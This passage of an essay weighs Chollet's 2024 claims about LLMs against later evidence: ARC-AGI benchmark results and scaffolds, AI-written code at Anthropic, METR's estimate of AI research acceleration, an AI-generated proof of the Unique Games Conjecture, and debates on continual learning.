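| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 82.8% | 75.7% | – |
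| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 91.5% | 87.5% | – |

Chollet conceded a lot in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), where he credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He wrote that LLMs had long been unable to recombine what they knew into a new program, and that "The o series of models fixes that." Only three months earlier, ARC Prize had described o1, the first of that series, as another way of fitting a curve to training data, and had expected such systems to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning.

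Chollet did not concede that scaling had worked. GPT-3 scored 0% on the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, despite a huge increase in scale, and he argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced o3's results. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judges them, but he called this speculation. ARC Prize (2025) later put reasoning systems on a par with the invention of LLMs.

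The token counts are consistent with o3 doing a lot of its searching within an answer. In the cheaper test, each attempt ran to about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a short novel. But by Chollet's description, the "programs" in those attempts were plain-language instructions that the LLM carried out itself, with no Python interpreter. This is close to what Patel's optimistic friends had expected to add to LLMs. Chollet was right that larger models of the old kind weren't making progress on ARC, but the optimists seem to have been right that the missing piece would come soon and could be built on an LLM.

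Chollet's answer about 80% applied only if nobody had prepared the model for the test, but OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles and gave no further details. Those puzzles exist to teach solvers the format, so training on them is a milder problem than practicing on millions of imitations. Still, ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

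The larger run also cost about $4,560 per puzzle at the prices ARC Prize later used, while a person would do one for about $5. Chollet said that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. His new criterion was that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the prize

ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grids and the hidden rules, but its makers chose puzzles that resist brute-force search and often combine several rules. People averaged about 60%, and the released version of o3 scored about 3%.

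Mowshowitz had quoted a prediction market that gave a 23% chance of someone claiming the prize by the end of 2024 and 51% by the end of 2025. Nobody claimed it by either date. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best 2024 entry fell well short of 85%. In 2025 the contest moved to the harder puzzles, and ARC Prize lists a top private score of 24.0%, at 20 cents a puzzle. The traders were somewhat too optimistic about the timing, though in June 2024 they were betting on a contest that used the old puzzles.

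The prize was won in December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. All four teams' systems ran offline, and the winners published their solutions.

One of the top systems, described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, works rather like Greenblatt's. Its agents, all running on one open LLM, write and test programs for a puzzle before another agent revises the results. It scored 87.22% on the leaderboard that contestants see during the contest, using four modest graphics cards for twelve hours. So the approach no longer needs a commercial model or a huge budget. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices rather than any single component, so both sides of the scaffold argument can cite the result.

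JWS had promised to change their opinion if someone beat ARC within the prize's rules, and these teams did so on a harder version. In a 2025 talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet still argued that simply making models larger had run its course. He expected the field to move towards systems that work out new solutions much as a programmer does. This fairly describes what Frieder's agents do, although an LLM writes the programs.

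### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the single puzzle with a series of small games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a few permitted actions, and must experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need the first time they play. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

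Models scored poorly at first. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and both models stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the semi-private games, at 7.78%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the models' difficulty to memory. With the official scaffold, no leading model got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels after OpenAI changed the scaffold to let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grew long.

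In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with its weights unchanged.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% on the semi-private games. These are the results with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning:

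| Model | Standard scaffold | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

JWS's objection to Greenblatt's scaffold is much weaker against the adapter. Greenblatt put his own ideas about ARC into the prompts, but the adapter only lets a model keep what it has already worked out. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold is somewhere in between, because it prescribes a method without revealing the rules of any game.

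These results are also the closest so far to what Chollet asked for in 2024, a model that adapts on the fly and learns quickly. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize saw it turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. Frieder's agents, which scored 75.56% on the contest leaderboard for these games, also changed no weights while playing. They kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. JWS's definition, which says learning requires new weights, is hard to keep because it implies that those agents learned nothing about the games they were winning.

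ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model passed 85%, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. If ordinary people also find it hard, ARC Prize will have given up the contrast between human and AI performance that made the first version interesting, and Chollet's own criterion for AGI will be closer to being met.

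### Practice, format and cost

Low ARC scores have several times turned out to depend on the test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol could play games that its official score suggested it couldn't, and a budget limit would have hidden o3's best result. This weakens the argument by elimination that Chollet made in 2024. Greenblatt had already found that GPT-4o often misread the colors in larger grids, so even then some of its failures probably weren't failures of reasoning.

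High scores have the opposite problem, because a narrow system can evidently score well if its makers know what kind of puzzle to expect. ARC Prize found that by the end of 2024 a large combination of low-compute contest entries could solve 81% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though nobody would have called any of those entries generally intelligent. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of the one Frieder started from, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest leaderboard. That beats the previous year's winning score, although on a different set of puzzles.

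Companies that train the largest models also know what ARC looks like, and they can generate as many similar puzzles and games as they want. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't stop a company from training the model on similar puzzles. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a 2025 forum post about his views, reports a similar but broader complaint from Chollet, who attributes some of the models' apparent progress to brittle fixes by human annotators.

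Chollet claimed, for example, that models could decode only the common shifts of the Caesar cipher. JWS at first doubted this but concluded that it was true of the models of the time. The alphabet allows only 25 shifts, so a company could generate training text for all of them in an afternoon. A model that now decoded a shift of 11 might have learned the general rule or might just have been trained on that shift. A better test would use a newly invented cipher, such as one that shifts each letter by the length of the previous word.

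## What models have done at work and in research

A whole job is harder to imitate in training than a puzzle, and nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved research problem. Models' performance at work and in research is therefore a useful check on their puzzle scores. Chollet and JWS both made predictions about that performance in 2024.

### Programmers

Patel asked Chollet how soon a boss would realize that a junior programmer was an LLM. "Probably on the first day," Chollet answered. He said that engineers used LLMs as a replacement for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers look up short pieces of code. He used them very little because he thinks programming is mostly problem-solving. He argued that if LLMs could develop software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers anymore.

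Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Anthropic's stock-market filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude's share was in the low single digits when Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

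More code doesn't mean people get proportionally more done. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but in a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that output had risen about fourfold. The State of AI noted Anthropic's caution that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Even a fourfold gain would be hard to get from a Stack Overflow replacement. If writing code takes up 40% of someone's time, and AI did all of it instantly but nothing else, that person would get only about 1.7 times as much done. To reach four times, AI would have to take over much of the planning, testing and debugging as well. The reported gains, though, are people's guesses about their own output, and those people work for the company that sells the tool.

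Nobody seems to have run Patel's thought experiment, but the research group Epoch AI came fairly close. For "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. A manager at Epoch would still notice something wrong, but might mistake the model for a weak colleague.

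Models' record at work and in research is weak evidence about whether they can handle novelty, because Chollet had already conceded that memorization can automate jobs. In one case Claude worked on its own and shipped more than 800 fixes, which its supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic explained that the work is slow and that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in their heads, but Chollet never denied that models have better memories than people.

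Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. The best speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That looks more like problem-solving, but a model can change the code, time it and try again, so the speedup alone doesn't show how many attempts it needed.

Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, which can be checked in June 2029. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* cites a Stanford study that found entry-level software employment had fallen nearly 20% since late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady. Fortune (2026) also reported fewer openings for beginners, but said that AI was not definitely the cause. Neither report settles the prediction, which is about the total number of engineers. If beginners made up a fifth of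 the profession, a 20% drop among them would shrink the total by only 4%, and some of the drop came before Chollet made his prediction.

The number of engineers that companies eventually employ won't test his theory very well either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who spend their time on review, supervision and the hardest problems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. So engineers can keep their jobs even if models learn to solve new problems, and could lose their jobs even if models only memorize.

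### The speed of AI research

In the comments on *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, JWS wrote that they did not expect systems based mainly on LLMs to bring an "exponential" increase in the rate of scientific research or AI development in the near future. They expected researchers to use LLMs as tools, but also expected new problems to stay difficult and real-world constraints to keep slowing progress.

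The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

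| Basis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

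This is a big effect by any ordinary standard, and JWS's comment seems too pessimistic. It isn't literally an exponential increase, since one doubling doesn't show that the rate will keep doubling. JWS also limited the prediction to the current paradigm and said a new breakthrough would void it. If reasoning systems matter as much as the invention of LLMs, as ARC Prize believes, they could count as that breakthrough, but then the prediction was much narrower than it sounded.

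Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

JWS expected LLMs to remain tools, and that still describes most of the work. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 90% of Anthropic's research and development involves what the company calls collaboration, in which Claude does large chunks under close direction. But Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised, which is more than most people mean by a tool. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, and Epoch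 found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work.

### New proofs and old techniques

Mathematics is a better test of novelty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which a list of rules fixes the time difference between pairs of clocks, for example that clock B is three hours ahead of clock A. If all the rules are consistent, you can easily solve the puzzle by setting one clock and working out the rest. If a few rules are wrong, this method fails, because one bad rule can throw off every clock set after it. The conjecture is that for clocks with enough hours on the dial, it is NP-hard to tell a list in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. This means that no efficient method can always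 do it unless P = NP. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is also NP-hard.

Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If so, the system can't simply have retrieved a stored solution. It may have built the construction from familiar pieces, but building from familiar pieces is what Chollet means by program synthesis.

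Chollet could still ask how much searching the proof took. A system with a proof checker can make a huge number of attempts and keep one that passes, much as Greenblatt kept the programs that fitted the examples. It can't have guessed blindly, because a proof with 100 steps and only 10 choices at each step allows 10^100 possibilities, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some part of the system must have been good at picking promising directions. But the finished proof doesn't record the failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether the system meets Chollet's definition of intelligence, which requires learning quickly from little data. It is also unclear what efficiency would mean here, since human experts had worked on the conjecture for years without proving it.

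The recent elliptic curve records are much weaker evidence of novelty. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers and fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. Drawing the tangent to the curve at that point leads to another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. This curve has rank 1.

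Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). Chollet's theory allows for this, since applying a known method harder or more skillfully doesn't require inventing a new one. The records are real achievements, because mathematicians had the same technique for twenty years, but they are not evidence that AI can invent techniques.

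Epoch's results on research tasks also support Chollet's case. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results are hard to reconcile with the Unique Games proof if novelty is a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

The difference may come from feedback. A proof checker detects failed attempts, so a system can keep trying until one works. Open-ended research has no reliable equivalent, and a model that can't judge its own work has little basis for abandoning its first idea. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison isn't fair because OpenAI published a success while Epoch graded ordinary tasks. One celebrated proof also falls short of the "critical mass of cases" Chollet had asked for.

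### Learning on the job

Patel argued for scaling in 2024, but working with the models made him more cautious. In his June 2025 essay, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, find clips and help write essays. He rated the results 5 out of 10, but it bothered him more that the tools didn't get better with practice. In his view, people are useful mainly because they keep learning, and less because of raw intelligence. An LLM could pick up his style during a session but lost it when the session ended.

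Patel compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then writing notes for the next student, who has never played either. No set of notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, because models could do many tasks but couldn't build up the context a job needs.

This brought him closer to Chollet's view, but he did not fully agree. In the same essay he insisted that the latest models were actually reasoning, and called one of them a "baby general intelligence". He complained that models forget, even after handling something new quite well.

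Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He agreed that the problem was unsolved, but thought that even models stuck at their current level would transform the economy as people built around what the models could do. He granted that Patel had put a lot of work into his tools, but thought that far more could be done. For example, Patel could give a model a curated set of examples of his style. If a coding model kept undoing a hard-won optimization, a comment in the code could explain why to keep it. In response to the saxophone example, Mowshowitz said that a model's user can send in the same student in the same state of mind as many times as they like, with a library of notes. He was confident that he could eventually write a program that made a robot play almost perfectly.

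The robot shows that a system can store a skill outside the model's weights, but it isn't a complete answer, because a person would still have to turn practice into a program. The agents that won at ARC-AGI-3 by keeping files of confirmed rules stored what they learned without a person's help, though a game is much shorter than a job.

Mowshowitz's better argument was that companies spend years training people, often at a loss, but few had put comparable effort into an AI system for one particular job. An American doctor, for example, needs four years of medical school and then a residency. Poor results from a hundred hours of experiments therefore don't show what that much effort would achieve with AI. Greenblatt, who also responded to Patel, thought that fine-tuning would probably fix the podcast tools, but that most useful tasks were held back by other problems, such as models getting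 confused or being bad at acting on their own.

Patel made another argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this made little sense if the companies were close to a system that learns like a person, because such a system could pick up these skills at work. His argument is very close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

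Continual learning was still an open problem in 2026. In May, the researcher Andrew Lampinen described a growing sense that it is one of the areas where AI lags people most, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* In August, Patel repeated his saxophone example in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and wrote that models couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if they kept only written notes between sessions.

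### Timelines and new methods

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that both would happen sooner. He thought the tax work broke down into short, familiar steps that are easy to check, and he did not think human accountants would be hard to match, since one at a prestigious firm had left out his city tax.

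Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research first and continual learning to follow soon after. METR's findings suggest that this speedup has begun, although a doubling on well-specified tasks is much less than the full automation of research he had in mind. Neither of Patel's dates has arrived yet.

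Mowshowitz's short timelines depend on new techniques as well as scale. He agreed that developers would run out of data if they only kept feeding models more of it. He thought matching human learning would take a technique about as important as the one behind reasoning models, but he expected people to find it fairly quickly. By his account, OpenAI took about four months to build its first reasoning model once it knew the idea worked.

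In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a widely quoted survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The survey is less relevant to Mowshowitz's view than it seems, partly because it recorded researchers' beliefs before nearly all the results described here. It also asked about current approaches, so he could have agreed with the majority and still expected AGI soon.
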